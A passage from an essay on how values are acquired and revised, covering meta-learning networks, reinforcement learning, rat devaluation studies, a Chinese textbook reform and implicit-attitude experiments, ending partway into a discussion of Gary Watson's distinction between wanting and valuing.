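In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) tried to get a network to learn to combine ideas without building in roles. They trained it on a long series of tiny invented languages. In each, some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations, such as repeating a circle three times. The network was given a few examples and then had to apply an operation to a word it had seen only on its own. Training gradually adjusted its connections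 so it got better at learning any new language of this kind. They then froze the connections and tested the network.

They also gave the test to 25 people, who saw 14 examples and then translated 10 new phrases. The people answered exactly right 80.7 per cent of the time, and the network 82.4 per cent. The network got every phrase right when Lake and Baroni took only its best guess for each. These figures come from the most systematic of ten training runs. Lake and Baroni had mixed typical human mistakes into the training at about the rate people make them, so the close match is less surprising than it looks.

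Later studies disagree. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that similarly trained networks could handle combinations of colours and animals that were missing from their examples. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) found a severe lack of compositionality in Lake and Baroni's method. It adds that one successful network would not have refuted Fodor and Pylyshyn, because they never denied that a network could implement a systematic mind. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the network did poorly on rules only slightly different from those in its training, and behaved unsystematically even on many problems of the kind it had trained on. They also point out that the people in the experiment needed no special training, though adults have had decades of practice with language.

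Current language models can tell "Audrey forgave Max" from "Max forgave Audrey". The remaining dispute is about whether anything in the training guarantees this ability, and what the network contains when it succeeds. If a network learns only by small adjustments to its connections but ends up keeping track of who did what to whom, that would support associationism about learning and count against associationism about mental structure. Someone could then install a value in the network through experience alone, but the value would have parts that the network could recombine.

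### Learning a rule from examples

Parents seldom state the rules of honesty exactly, so children have to work some of them out. In *The case for moral empiricism*, Shaun Nichols (2021) argues that people can acquire complex moral representations by statistical learning and need not be born with them. In one form of this learning, people treat the fact that something never happens as evidence.

Suppose the girl, at six, is deciding between two rules: that one must never say anything untrue, and that one must never deceive anyone. In a month she hears a hundred untrue remarks. Twenty-five are attempts to deceive, and the rest are jokes, stories and honest mistakes. Five of the remarks, all attempts to deceive, get someone scolded. If the rule were against everything untrue, and offenders were scolded at random, the chance that all five would be attempts to deceive would be about (1/4)⁵, or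 one in a thousand. If the rule is only against deception, all five had to be. So even if she started out thinking the broad rule ten times as likely as the narrow one, she should now think the narrow one about a hundred times as likely.

She has learned a lot from five scoldings by noticing that nobody got scolded for a fairy tale. But she could do this only because she could already formulate both rules, and statistical learning doesn't explain where that ability came from. Her conclusion also depends on which cases she sees. If her parents had kept all jokes and stories out of the house, the same five scoldings would have given her almost no evidence about which rule was right.

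### Changing a means

Once a value has content, other thoughts can change it. Suppose at fifteen the girl tells teachers the truth only because she wants her friends to trust her. She values their trust at 10 and thinks she has a 90 per cent chance of getting it if she tells the truth, and a 30 per cent chance if she covers for people, so telling the truth is worth 9 to her and covering 3.

Then a friend mentions that nobody has confided in Sam since he reported a fight. She concludes that she had misjudged what her friends want, and now puts her chance of keeping their trust at 20 per cent if she tells the truth and 80 per cent if she covers. She still values keeping their trust at 10, so truth-telling is now worth 2 and covering 8, and she decides to cover. A single remark about someone else has reversed her instrumental values, though nobody has praised her for lying or jeered at her for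 honesty.

If she hears the next day that Sam had also been passing on people's secrets, she can immediately return to her first estimate. She may also resist the inference by doubting the story or by deciding that friends who expect her to lie aren't worth having. She can use logic to see that some of her thoughts don't fit together, but not to decide which of them to give up. If she also values honesty for its own sake, the news about Sam removes only one of her reasons for it.

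Someone can therefore change an agent's instrumental value just by changing a belief it depends on, even if the new belief is false. But they then have to protect the false belief from anything else the agent might learn.

### Final values and argument

Hume thought reasoning could do little more than this. In the *Treatise* he allowed that a desire can be unreasonable if it rests on a false belief that something exists, or if the person has chosen means that won't work. Wanting something for its own sake need not involve either mistake. He concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger".

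Anyone who tries to argue the girl out of a final value for honesty faces this difficulty. If he offers only facts, such as that honest people earn less, she can accept them all and still value honesty. If he appeals to another value, such as her friends' happiness, he will move her only if she already holds it, and even then he has only pointed out a conflict between two things she cares about. If Hume was right, a controller would have to install a final value by some means other than argument, but would then not have to worry about arguments against it.

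The usual reply is that people also revise final values by making them fit with their other values and with their judgements about particular cases. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), called the state in which they all fit together reflective equilibrium. Suppose the girl holds, as a final value, that one ought never to deceive anyone. A boy who means to beat up her brother asks where he is hiding. She is sure that she ought to lie, so after some thought she revises the principle to allow deceiving people who want the truth in order to hurt someone. She has changed a final value without deducing the change from a deeper one.

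A Humean can accept the story but say that the girl cares about her brother and that one desire has limited another. Desires also don't contradict each other as beliefs do. Someone who wants to stay up late and wants to be rested tomorrow has a problem, but she hasn't made a mistake. Two principles about what one ought to do can contradict each other, but the Humean will say that a person gives one up only because she wants to be consistent.

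Philosophers still disagree about this, partly because they disagree about whether an endorsed commitment is more like a desire or a belief. On either view, thinking can change what the girl values for its own sake, as long as she has other values and judgements to reason from. An agent that valued only the number of red cars in the street would have no other values to reason from. The reflective equilibrium a person reaches also depends on where they start, so a controller who gave a child values and judgements that already fitted together could expect them to survive a good deal of reflection.

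### A rat's reasons for pressing a lever

Rats can do something that looks like the girl's reasoning about Sam. In 1981, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported an experiment in which hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food while another kind arrived regardless of what they did. Adams and Dickinson then removed the lever and made some rats ill after they ate the food they had worked for, and others ill after they ate the other food. Then they gave the rats the lever again, but no food. The rats that had come to dislike the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

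Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation. Thorndike's law of effect wrongly predicts that both groups would press equally, because food had followed pressing, illness never had, and pressing during the test had no consequences that could teach the rats anything new. The rats must have stored what the lever produced and combined this with what they later learned about the food.

Dickinson attributed a belief and a desire to such rats: the belief that pressing causes food and the desire for the food. An associationist can instead propose two links, from pressing to food and from food to nausea. But the first link doesn't specify that pressing causes food. It could explain why a rat thinks of food when it presses, but it is less clear how it would explain why the rat presses to get food. The experiment rules out Thorndike's account but doesn't settle whether rats have beliefs.

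Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which computers learn by trial and error, distinguish two ways to choose an action. A model-free learner stores how well each action has turned out, but not what the action leads to. The temporal-difference rule that earlier gave a tone its value is model-free. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and what each result is worth, and uses both to calculate the action's value when it has to choose.

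Suppose pressing a lever produces food nine times out of ten, and the food is worth 1. Both learners value pressing at 0.9. The food then makes them ill, and its worth falls to −1. The model-based learner multiplies this new worth by the 0.9 probability of getting food, gets −0.9, and stops pressing. The model-free learner still has the old value of 0.9 stored, and keeps pressing until pressing itself turns out badly.

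According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, model-based learning is probably the part of reinforcement learning that fits the old notion of association least well, because it uses structured knowledge of how actions relate to outcomes. It needs less experience than model-free learning but more computation, and it goes wrong if the learner's picture of the world is wrong. People seem to use both methods, and with enough practice an action they once had to plan can become a habit.

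Rats form habits too. In 1982 Adams reported that rats that had earned about 100 food pellets by pressing a lever pressed less after learning to avoid the food, but rats that had earned 500 did not. Similarly, a girl with years of practice might go on telling the truth after she has stopped seeing any point in it.

The model-based learner still has to find out what the food is worth, a process psychologists call incentive learning. Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then tested them when they were full, again without giving them any food. The full rats pressed less only if they had previously eaten that food when full. Similarly, Balleine and Dickinson found that rats that had been ill once after drinking sugar water kept pressing the lever that used to produce it until they tasted it again.

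Dickinson used to illustrate it with a visit to Sicily. He ate watermelon there, was ill that night after drinking too much wine, and went looking for more watermelon the next day. It was only when he came across it again that he discovered it disgusted him.

In these experiments, a represented goal guides what the rat does, but the rat has to learn by experience what the goal is worth. This is close to Hume's view that reason finds the means and feeling supplies the end. By changing how the rat experiences one food, a controller could change all its non-habitual ways of getting that food without retraining any of them. People may learn what some of their ends are worth in the same way, as when someone gets the promotion he wanted and finds that he dislikes the job. But honesty can't be tasted as food can, and these experiments don't show whether a commitment to honesty works like a rat's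 desire for sugar.

### How a history could give a state its content

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the American philosopher Fred Dretske argued that a state can get its content from learning history. If he is right, learning history and content need not be competing explanations of what the girl does, though they have looked that way so far.

Dretske started with the idea that one thing can indicate another, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer indicates the temperature. Suppose a certain state occurs in a bird's brain whenever a particular kind of butterfly is near. At first the state makes no difference to what the bird does. After eating a few of these butterflies and getting sick, the bird learns to turn away whenever the state occurs. It learns this because the state indicates that butterfly. Dretske thought the state then has the job of indicating the butterfly, and so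 comes to represent it. If a harmless lookalike later triggers the state, the state misrepresents what is there.

Dretske distinguished what triggers behaviour from what set up the connection behind it. When a bird turns away from a butterfly, the butterfly triggers the turn, but the bird turns away rather than attacking because of what its internal state indicated while it was learning. In this sense, what the state represents helps to explain what the bird does. Dretske gave a related account of desire, in which a desire for water is, roughly, an internal condition that makes water reinforcing.

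If Dretske was right, hugs and scoldings could produce the girl's honesty, and it could still be about something. But it doesn't follow that training could give her the thought that one ought not to deceive people. The bird's state represents butterflies without having a subject and a predicate, so his theory explains how learning can produce content better than how it can produce structure.

A well-known objection to Dretske's theory uses Donald Davidson's thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, assembles an exact duplicate of a person. Suppose the duplicate is of the girl. It has never learned anything, so on Dretske's theory it has no beliefs or desires. Yet it would walk into the kitchen, own up to the broken cup and explain what is wrong with lying. If the duplicate does all this without content, it is hard to see how content could make the girl do it.

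Dretske accepted that such a duplicate has no beliefs. On his view, content explains how the girl's brain came to be organised so that she owns up, whereas the duplicate's brain is organised that way because of lightning. This answer is consistent, but it gives content less influence over what the girl does next than most people would suppose. Knowing how her brain is organised now would be enough to predict her behaviour.

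### What a new textbook changed

Someone who can't change a person's belief by pairing can still choose what information that person gets. The Chinese government did this on a large scale between 2004 and 2010, when it introduced a new high-school curriculum intended partly to shape students' political views. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, measured how well it worked.

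Provinces switched to the new curriculum in different years, and only for students starting high school, so students a year ahead kept the old books. In 2013, Cantoni and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University who had started high school in 29 provinces between 2006 and 2009. About 94 per cent recognised the cover of the politics textbook they should have used.

Students with the new books were younger on average and came disproportionately from certain provinces, so a plain comparison would have been misleading. Cantoni and colleagues instead used the equation

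answer = province + year of entry + β × new curriculum + error

Here β is the effect of the new curriculum. Suppose trust in officials rises by 0.3 points between one year's students and the next in a province that switches, but by only 0.1 in provinces that don't. The estimate of β is then 0.2. Richer provinces tended to switch earlier, but lasting differences between provinces cancel out in this calculation.

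| Subject | What the government wanted | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officials | More trust | Students trusted officials more and thought bribery less common |
| Democracy | Support for "socialist democracy" | Students thought China more democratic and were warier of unconstrained democracy |
| Economy | Support for a strong role for the state | Students were more sceptical of free markets |
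| Identity | A Chinese identity shared by all ethnic groups | Slight movement in the intended direction, not statistically significant |
| Environment | More concern | Movement in the opposite direction, not statistically significant |

The clear effects were about 10 to 20 per cent of a standard deviation. Cantoni and colleagues also estimated what share of the students who would not otherwise have held a view adopted it because of the new books. The share was 8 per cent for the median question and over 20 per cent for more than a quarter of the questions. Even the youngest students had left school almost a year earlier, so the effects had lasted for some time. Trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general had not changed, which suggests that the books hadn't simply made students more trusting.

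Behaviour changed less than opinions. Students with the new books were less likely to have invested in stocks and bonds, but they were not reliably more active in politics or more likely to have worked with students from ethnic minorities. Students had few opportunities for political activity, so this was a rather weak test.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the students' reported opinions. Only 18.6 per cent of the undergraduates responded, and students at China's most prestigious university may absorb textbooks unusually well, though they also have a reputation for being liberal and critical of the government. Some may have given answers they thought were safe, but Cantoni and colleagues collected the answers privately and avoided questions like those in exams, and plenty of students reported low trust in officials. They later gave a paper version to 347 students who had not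 answered the online survey. The effects went in the same direction on 8 of 12 measures, but the results on whether ordinary people can judge their leaders well were quite different. The finding about free markets comes from a single question.

The change in views about democracy is hard to explain as a change in valence. Students thought that China had more democracy and that too much of it was risky, which is what the new textbooks taught. If the books had only made democracy seem more or less pleasant, students should have become generally warmer or cooler towards it. Still, we can't separate the effects of facts and arguments from those of repetition in this study. The word "election" appeared twice in the old textbooks and 120 times in the new ones, and students who used the new ones also knew more about village elections.

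The government had the most success with beliefs about how officials behave and how institutions work. It had less success with national identity and the environment, which are closer to what people value for its own sake. It may have put less effort into the environment, which the new books did not emphasise much. Cantoni and colleagues also suggest that students may have seen protecting the environment as a threat to economic growth, another government priority.

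## Experiments that compare pairings with information and reasons

The Chinese textbooks gave students facts and arguments together with a lot of repetition. In a laboratory, psychologists can show one group only pairings and give another only a sentence, then compare the effects. If an attitude is an association, repeated pairings should change it gradually, and a single good reason should not change it.

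Most of the experiments measure implicit attitudes, which are evaluations that researchers detect indirectly, for instance from reaction times. Asking people what they like would be a poor test, since nobody doubts that reasons can change what people tell an experimenter. The best-known measure is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues published in 1998. A participant sorts faces and words as fast as she can with two keys. In one round, faces from group A share a key with pleasant words and faces from group B share a key with unpleasant ones. In another round, the groups swap keys. If she takes 700 milliseconds on average in the first round and 850 in the second, she seems to find it easier to put group A together with good things. Researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation of her reaction times, so if that is 300 milliseconds, she scores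 0.5.

Most of these experiments study how much people like strangers, invented groups or unfamiliar symbols, and some study racial attitudes. Hardly any study a value that someone has lived by for years. A participant has no reason to defend her liking for a stranger she read about five minutes ago, so the experiments probably exaggerate how easily any method would change a settled value. They are better evidence of which methods work than of how well they work.

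### Two theories of what pairing does

In 2009, Chris Mitchell, Jan De Houwer and Peter Lovibond argued that people learn from pairings by forming beliefs about them. On this propositional theory, someone who repeatedly hears a tone before a shock comes to believe that the tone signals the shock, and fears the tone because of that belief. They also argued that no separate, automatic process links the tone to the shock. The theory easily explains why people sweat at a tone when an experimenter has merely told them that it will bring a shock.

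It also offers a different explanation of blocking, in which a cue that already predicts an outcome prevents learning about a new cue. Suppose a woman gets a rash from prawns, and an equally bad rash from prawns with peanuts. If two allergens together would give her a worse rash than one, she can infer that peanuts are harmless. If prawns alone give her the worst possible rash, she can't infer anything about peanuts. In experiments of this kind, people show more blocking if they have first learned that the effects of different causes add up. The Rescorla-Wagner equation always adds the cues' strengths together, so it has no term for that information.

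If Mitchell and colleagues are right, the moderate effects of evaluative conditioning come from something like reasoning. In support of this, *Attitudes as propositional representations* reviews studies in which the effects of pairings depended partly on how the paired things were related and on whether the information was true.

Bertram Gawronski and Galen Bodenhausen developed the main rival theory from 2006 on. They think an associative process links things that occur together, whether or not the person believes they belong together. A propositional process then checks the resulting reactions against the person's other beliefs, and the person may reject some of those reactions. On this model, implicit measures mostly reflect the associations, while what people say mostly reflects the beliefs that have passed the check.

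People often see sunscreen mentioned together with skin cancer because sunscreen helps prevent it. If all attitudes were associations, this pairing should make people dislike sunscreen. If all attitudes depend on beliefs about how things are related, people should like sunscreen on every measure, since they believe it prevents cancer. On Gawronski and Bodenhausen's model, people may say they like sunscreen and still show some dislike on an implicit measure. But the model is hard to refute, because it also allows a conclusion reached by reasoning to form a new association.

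### Describing pairings instead of showing them

Kurdi and Banaji compared two ways of changing attitudes. In the pairing method, people see members of one invented group with pleasant pictures and members of another with unpleasant ones. In the statement method, they only read that they will see such pairings later. In six experiments published in 2017, with 6,492 participants, statements shifted IAT scores more than real pairings did, and people who got both changed no more than people who got only the statements. *Attitude Change via Repeated Evaluative Pairings Versus Evaluative Statements* (2019) reported experiments with 5,317 participants, which found that conclusions people drew from the statements also affected what they learned from the pairings.

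The difference was greater in children. In 2020, Tessa Charlesworth, Kurdi and Banaji reported that children formed new implicit attitudes from statements but not from repeated pairings. If this held for values, the girl's parents might have taught her more by telling her that honesty is good than by hugging her. But a picture in an experiment is a much weaker reward than a mother's hug, and children have far more experience of hugs.

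An associationist could point out that a sentence like "the Niffians are good" also pairs two ideas, but it does so only once, so it should have less effect than dozens of pairings. *How effectively can implicit evaluations be updated?* (Mann, Kurdi and Banaji, 2019) provides a better reason to doubt this reply. Unpleasant pairings first made people dislike a group. Statements about how the group had behaved then overrode the dislike, but an instruction to suppose something about the group did not. Someone who supposes that a group is kind has the ideas of the group and of kindness in mind together, just as someone who believes it does. An account based only on which ideas occur together has trouble explaining why believing it makes such a difference.

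For a controller, this is both convenient and inconvenient. One sentence can save a lot of training, but the learner has to believe it.

### One fact against a hundred

Some earlier experiments had supported the associationist prediction. Robert Rydell, Allen McConnell and colleagues had people read about 100 kind acts by a stranger called Bob, and then about varying numbers of unkind ones. People's stated opinions of Bob changed quickly, but their implicit evaluations changed slowly, by a little more with each additional batch of unkind acts, as one would expect if these evaluations averaged everything that had accompanied his name.

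Cone and Ferguson (2014), in *He Did What?*, used a similar procedure but chose the new information differently. After learning about 100 of Bob's good deeds, people were told a single new fact, that a court had convicted him of molesting children. Their implicit evaluations of him reversed completely. Across six experiments, evaluations reversed when people thought the new fact was highly diagnostic, meaning that it revealed what Bob was really like.

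An associationist can explain some of this with the size of the outcome. Suppose the kind acts have brought the strength of Bob's association to 1, and each new item closes 30 per cent of the gap between that strength and the item's value. An ordinary unkind act worth −1 would lower the strength to 0.4. A crime worth −5 creates a gap of 6, so it would lower the strength to −0.8. A terrible fact could therefore reverse an association at once, without any reasoning about Bob's character.

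Mann and Ferguson (2015) tested this explanation in *Can We Undo Our First Impressions?*. In their story, a man breaks into and damages his neighbours' houses and carries off precious things. People formed a bad impression of him, then learned that the houses were on fire and that the precious things were children. According to SPSP's *Can We Undo Our First Impressions*, this changed their implicit evaluation of him from negative to positive.

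Other participants instead read that the man had jumped in front of a subway train to save a baby. In a pilot test, people had rated this just as positively as the rescue from the fire. If only the amount of good news mattered, both rescues should have had the same effect, but the subway rescue produced a much smaller shift and no reversal. The news about the fire had a larger effect because it changed the meaning of what participants already knew, giving them a reason to count the broken doors in his favour. An association between the man and broken doors has no meaning that new information could change.

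The reversal required people to think about the new information, so a controller couldn't rely on it with a distracted person. In a later experiment, Mann and Ferguson gave the explanation two days after the original story, and it still reversed the evaluation.

A similar discovery might help the girl at her new school. Suppose she learns that the classmates who jeered were protecting a boy who had been stealing from her. She might now take the jeers as a sign that she was right to speak up, which she could not have learned from any number of extra hugs.

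But part of the first impression can survive. *Reinterpreting Negative Behaviors* (Korkmaz and Ferguson, 2022) reports two experiments about people who did harm in order to save someone. Participants' implicit evaluations of these people reversed, but participants still associated them with threat. Likewise, the girl might become proud of having spoken up but still tense up when she sees her classmates.

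### When the relation opposes the pairing

Experiments like the sunscreen case test the effect of a pairing against the effect of a statement about how the paired things are related. In one series, people learned that certain medical products prevented unpleasant health conditions, and they said they liked the products. In the first two experiments, however, implicit measures showed dislike of the products, consistent with their pairing with those conditions. In the third, the implicit measures matched the stated relation, and researchers detected no effect of the pairing.

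*An Assimilative Effect of Stimulus Co-Occurrence on Evaluation Despite Contrasting Relational Information* uses Batman as its example. Batman often appears with criminals because he stops them. People like him, but perhaps slightly less than they would if he appeared with criminals less often. Such an effect is hard to detect because knowing that he fights crime has a stronger effect in the opposite direction. In three experiments, pairing one stimulus with another shifted evaluations of the first toward evaluations of the second, even though people knew the two were opposed.

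The relation between paired things can also affect evaluations without reversing them. *When People Co-occur with Good or Bad Events* compared statements such as "Bob causes positive outcomes" and "Bob predicts positive outcomes". Both pair Bob with something good, but they had different effects on both explicit and implicit evaluations. In *Implicit Evaluations Reflect Causal Information*, Kurdi, Morris and Cushman showed 1,082 people a machine that dispensed rewards. One kind of stimulus started the machine, while another was only present when the rewards came out. Implicit evaluations reflected which stimuli caused the rewards.

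*Propositional Accounts of Implicit Evaluation* (2020), by Kurdi and Yarrow Dunham, reviewed 30 papers in which people received relational information that contradicted the pairings. A larger meta-analysis in 2023 covered 660 effects from 23,255 adults. Its effects are positive when evaluations moved in the direction the relation implied and negative when they moved in the direction the pairing implied.

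| Measure | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What people said | 0.97 | 0.89 to 1.05 | 0.24 to 1.70 |
| Implicit measures | 0.27 | 0.19 to 0.35 | −0.46 to 1.00 |

The relation therefore usually had more influence than the pairing, but by a much smaller margin on implicit measures. The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average effect, and the prediction interval describes how much effects vary between settings. If the true effects on implicit measures follow a bell curve with this spread, about a quarter of them are below zero, meaning the pairing has more influence in those settings.

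The relation had more influence when the target was new to people and when they learned about the relation at about the same time as they saw the pairing. Both findings suggest that explanations would be less effective at undoing an old attitude, because old attitudes concern familiar things and the pairings happened long ago. Relations also had more influence on a test in which people see a face briefly and then rate an unfamiliar symbol than they had on the IAT, so some of the disagreement between laboratories may come from their choice of test.

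### Learning without noticing

People presumably have to notice pairings to reason about them, so likings that formed without anyone noticing the pairings would be good evidence for a separate associative process. Such likings would also matter to a controller, because people can't argue with an influence they are unaware of. Ingendahl, Woitzel and colleagues (2023), in *From Deviant Likes to Reversed Effects*, call the role of awareness a core question for research on evaluative conditioning.

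In a 2006 experiment by Rydell, McConnell and colleagues, people read about a stranger's good deeds. Just before each one, a negative word flashed on the screen too briefly to read. Afterwards they said they liked the man, but their IAT scores suggested that they disliked him. When the deeds were bad and the words positive, both results reversed. Each person seemed to have two opposite attitudes to the same man, one from reading about him and one from pairings they didn't know about.

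In 2018, Tobias Heycke and colleagues published two registered replications, whose plans they had fixed in advance. Implicit evaluations did not follow the flashed words in either study. The original finding was so influential that a larger team has run another registered replication, *Of Two Minds*, which is in press at *Psychological Science*.

The other well-known case is the surveillance task, which Michael Olson and Russell Fazio introduced in 2001. Participants act as security guards and watch a stream of pictures for particular targets. In the stream, one cartoon character repeatedly appears with pleasant words and images, and another with unpleasant ones. Participants came to prefer the first character, though they did not seem to have noticed the pairings.

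Twelve laboratories repeated this experiment in a 2021 study by Tal Moran and colleagues, with 1,478 participants. They used four rules to decide who had noticed the pairings. The people classed as unaware showed a small effect under Olson and Fazio's rule, but no reliable effect under any of the other three.

The choice of rule matters because misclassifying a few people can look like unconscious learning. Suppose 40 out of 100 participants notice the pairings and change their liking by half a standard deviation, while the other 60 don't change at all. If the rule misses 10 of the 40, it classifies 70 people as unaware, and their average change is 0.5 × 10/70, or about 0.07 standard deviations. An experimenter with enough participants would detect this effect, although nobody had learned anything without noticing the pairings.

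A study of blinking provides better evidence for a separate associative process. In 1985 Pierre Perruchet played people a tone that was followed by a puff of air to the eye on a random half of the trials. After several puffs in a row, people thought another puff was less likely, much as gamblers expect a run of luck to end, but they blinked more at the tone. Since belief and blinking moved in opposite directions, the belief could hardly have caused the blinking. Supporters of the propositional theory suggest instead that a run of recent puffs makes the eye more sensitive. Even if Perruchet's result does show an associative process, that process controls a reflex, and the evidence that pairings can create likings without people's awareness is now rather weak.

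### Are implicit attitudes beliefs?

Philosophers have used the same experiments to argue about what implicit attitudes are. Mandelbaum's *Attitude, Inference, Association* (2014) argues that implicit attitudes fail the usual test for associations because reasoning can change them. Mandelbaum proposes that people with an implicit racial bias have an unconscious, structured belief, such as the belief that Black men are dangerous, and not just a link between the ideas of Black men and danger. He accepts that free-standing associations exist, but thinks they explain much less than most psychologists suppose.

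In an experiment on friends and enemies by Gawronski and colleagues, people learned to like or dislike a stranger and were then told whether this stranger liked or disliked a second one. An associationist would expect their attitude toward the second stranger to be the sum of the positive and negative associations they had encountered.

| The first stranger is | He feels about the second stranger | Adding up the charges predicts | People's implicit attitude to the second stranger |
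| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | Liking | Positive | Positive |
| Bad | Liking | Roughly neutral | Negative |
| Bad | Dislike | Strongly negative | Positive |

People apparently reasoned that an enemy of a bad man is probably all right. Mandelbaum argued that an associationist can't fully explain this by saying that one of the negative reactions was inhibited, because inhibition might explain why people didn't dislike the second stranger, but not why they liked him.

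In a second experiment by Gawronski and colleagues, people heard who liked whom before they learned whether the first stranger was good or bad, and the pattern disappeared. If people had stored what they heard as beliefs and reasoned from them freely, the order should not have mattered so much. Gawronski's explanation is that people interpret information as it arrives. When they already know that the first stranger is bad, they take his dislike of the second stranger as a recommendation and store the second stranger as good.

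This explanation points to a gap in Mandelbaum's argument. He insisted that associative learning can produce a structured thought, so we can't tell what someone has stored just from how she learned it. By the same reasoning, an inference can leave only an association. Someone may work out that a stranger must be nice and afterwards keep only a pleasant feeling about him.

Mandelbaum's second example came from Pablo Briñol and colleagues. Students read a message urging their university to hire more African American professors. Some got strong arguments, such as that classes would become 25 per cent smaller with no rise in fees, while others got weak ones, such as that the university would look trendy. The two versions mentioned African American professors equally often and both said something positive about hiring them, but only the strong arguments improved scores on a racial IAT. Similarly,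 an article that praised vegetables for their vitamins improved scores, but one that praised their looks at weddings did not.

Nick Byrd has objected that experiments of this kind can't rule out associations. A reader who finds an argument convincing may go on to imagine excellent professors and small classes, and so countercondition herself. The strong message would then work because it prompts more pleasant thoughts. This objection is reasonable for the experiment on professors, but weaker for the man who rescued children from the fire, because the rescue on the subway tracks should also have prompted pleasant thoughts.

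In Mandelbaum's third example, Gretchen Sechrist and Charles Stangor told white students either that 81 per cent of their peers shared their racial attitudes or that most of them disagreed. Each student then chose a seat in a waiting room where a Black student was already sitting. Prejudiced students sat further away if they thought their peers agreed with them, and unprejudiced students sat closer. Agreement is pleasant, so if all it did was add good feeling, it should have made prejudiced students friendlier to the Black student. But where someone sits also depends on what she thinks others will approve of, which may have nothing to do with her implicit attitude. Mandelbaum replied that reaction times to words showed a similar pattern.

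Alex Madva argued that implicit attitudes are probably not beliefs because they don't respond properly to the logical form of other thoughts. Negation is the clearest test. In a 2008 experiment by Gawronski and colleagues, people practised rejecting racial stereotypes by pressing a "no" key whenever one appeared. Their implicit bias became stronger, whereas people who practised affirming the opposite of the stereotypes became less biased. A belief should weaken when someone keeps rejecting it, but an association might well become stronger because the practice repeatedly pairs the two things it links.

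Neil Levy took a position between the two. He accepted that implicit attitudes have enough structure to take part in some inferences, but thought they respond to evidence too unevenly to count as beliefs. He called them "patchy endorsements". If he is right, a good argument might sometimes change the girl's wince at the thought of owning up, but nobody could rely on an argument to do so.

Later findings have partly supported Mandelbaum's view. In 2019 Kurdi, Samuel Gershman and Banaji argued that implicit evaluations depend on model-free learning, which stores how well things have turned out without recording why. But in 2025 David Melnikoff and Kurdi reported that model-based calculation also shapes automatic evaluations. The same year, Kurdi, Dunham, Mandelbaum and another colleague published evidence that negation affects implicit attitudes as people form them. They compared adjectives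 that have a ready opposite with adjectives that don't. Someone who reads that a man is not dirty can think of him as clean, but it is harder to avoid processing the "not" when no opposite comes to mind.

These newer results on negation don't directly contradict the 2008 experiment, because people forming an opinion of a stranger have no old stereotype to overcome. Researchers also still disagree about consciousness. In 2026 Kurdi, Melnikoff and Adam Morris argued that implicit evaluations have some unconscious content, citing people's mistaken predictions about their own evaluations. Mandelbaum's theory requires some kind of unconscious content, but associations can be unconscious too.

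Few researchers on either side now expect implicit attitudes to be completely unaffected by information. They still disagree about whether an associative process operates alongside reasoning. Theories with and without such a process can both accommodate most of the results, partly because each kind allows more than one explanation of what people store and how they use it when tested. A purely associationist theory accounts for the results much less well.

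### How long the changes last

In 2014, Calvin Lai and colleagues tested 17 ways of reducing an implicit preference for white people over Black people, with 17,021 participants. Eight reduced the preference. In the most effective one, participants were asked to imagine, in vivid detail, that a white man attacked them and a Black man rescued them. Training that paired Black faces with good words also reduced the preference, but asking people to take another person's perspective or appealing to egalitarian values did not.

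The failure of the appeals to values is a problem for the view that implicit attitudes readily follow reasons. A defender of that view could answer that the people who read about the fire learned a relevant fact, while a person may accept that everyone deserves equal treatment without learning anything new about the groups in the test.

Two years later, Lai and colleagues tested nine interventions on 6,321 students, and this time they also measured the effects after a delay of several hours to several days. All nine, including one based on pairings and one based on a story, reduced the implicit preference immediately, but none still had an effect after the delay.

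Nilanjana Dasgupta and Greenwald reported in 2001 that pictures of admired Black people and disliked white people reduced the preference, and that the effect was still there a day later. Researchers later ran two close replications online, as part of a series of seven experiments with 6,953 people, and found no shift even immediately after people saw the pictures. In another of the seven, both repeated pairings and statements shifted the preference, so it could be changed.

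Changes to impressions of individual people last longer. *The Long-Term Effects of New Evidence on Implicit Impressions of Other People* reports three studies of new evidence that people found believable and revealing. In the first, with 396 participants, this evidence could change an implicit impression even after people had had time to consolidate the original memory. The later studies found that such changes could last for weeks or months. Still, *The robustness of implicit evaluation updating* describes demonstrations of lasting change as rare, especially from negative to positive, which is the direction most attempts to reduce prejudice have to go.

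An experimenter can control participants' experience of a stranger more easily than their experience of a racial group. Participants know only what the experimenter has told them about the stranger, and they learn nothing more about him after they go home. But they arrive with a lifetime of experience of racial groups, and afterwards they return to the same films, news and neighbourhoods. Honesty is more like a racial group than a stranger in this respect. Kurdi, Gershman and Banaji suggested that lasting change might require retraining in several contexts, which is similar to Bouton's advice for making extinction carry over to new contexts.

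Slow changes across a whole society may shift implicit attitudes in ways that a single afternoon's experiment can't. Kurdi, Charlesworth and Patrick Mair examined implicit attitudes in 33 countries from 2009 to 2019 and found a general decline in bias against stigmatised groups. They compared different volunteers in different years, so part of the decline could come from changes in who took the tests. If the decline is real, no single controller produced it, and we can't tell from it whether people learned from new pairings, new arguments or both.

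The interventions have also changed behaviour very little. In 2019 Patrick Forscher, Lai and colleagues combined 492 studies of attempts to change implicit measures, with 87,418 participants. The effects on implicit measures were mostly weak, below 0.3 standard deviations, and the effects on behaviour were generally trivial. Where behaviour did change, the change in the implicit measure did not explain it. Most of the studies used a single short session, so they provide little evidence about what years of training might do.

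If a psychologist spent an hour raising the girl's implicit liking for honesty, her score would probably return to about where it started by the end of the week. Even on the afternoon of the test, she might be no more likely to tell her teacher who broke the window.

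## When an installed liking counts as the agent's own value

Suppose the psychologist's hour had worked, and ten years later the girl still felt warmer about honesty because of it. That would be a lasting change in one of the girl's reactions, but whether she would also value honesty more depends on what valuing involves besides liking.

### Wanting and valuing

In *Free Agency* (1975), the philosopher Gary Watson distinguished wanting something from valuing it. One of his examples is a squash player who is losing badly and feels an urge to hit his opponent with the racquet. The player sees nothing good in injuring the man, not even a small good that other considerations outweigh.

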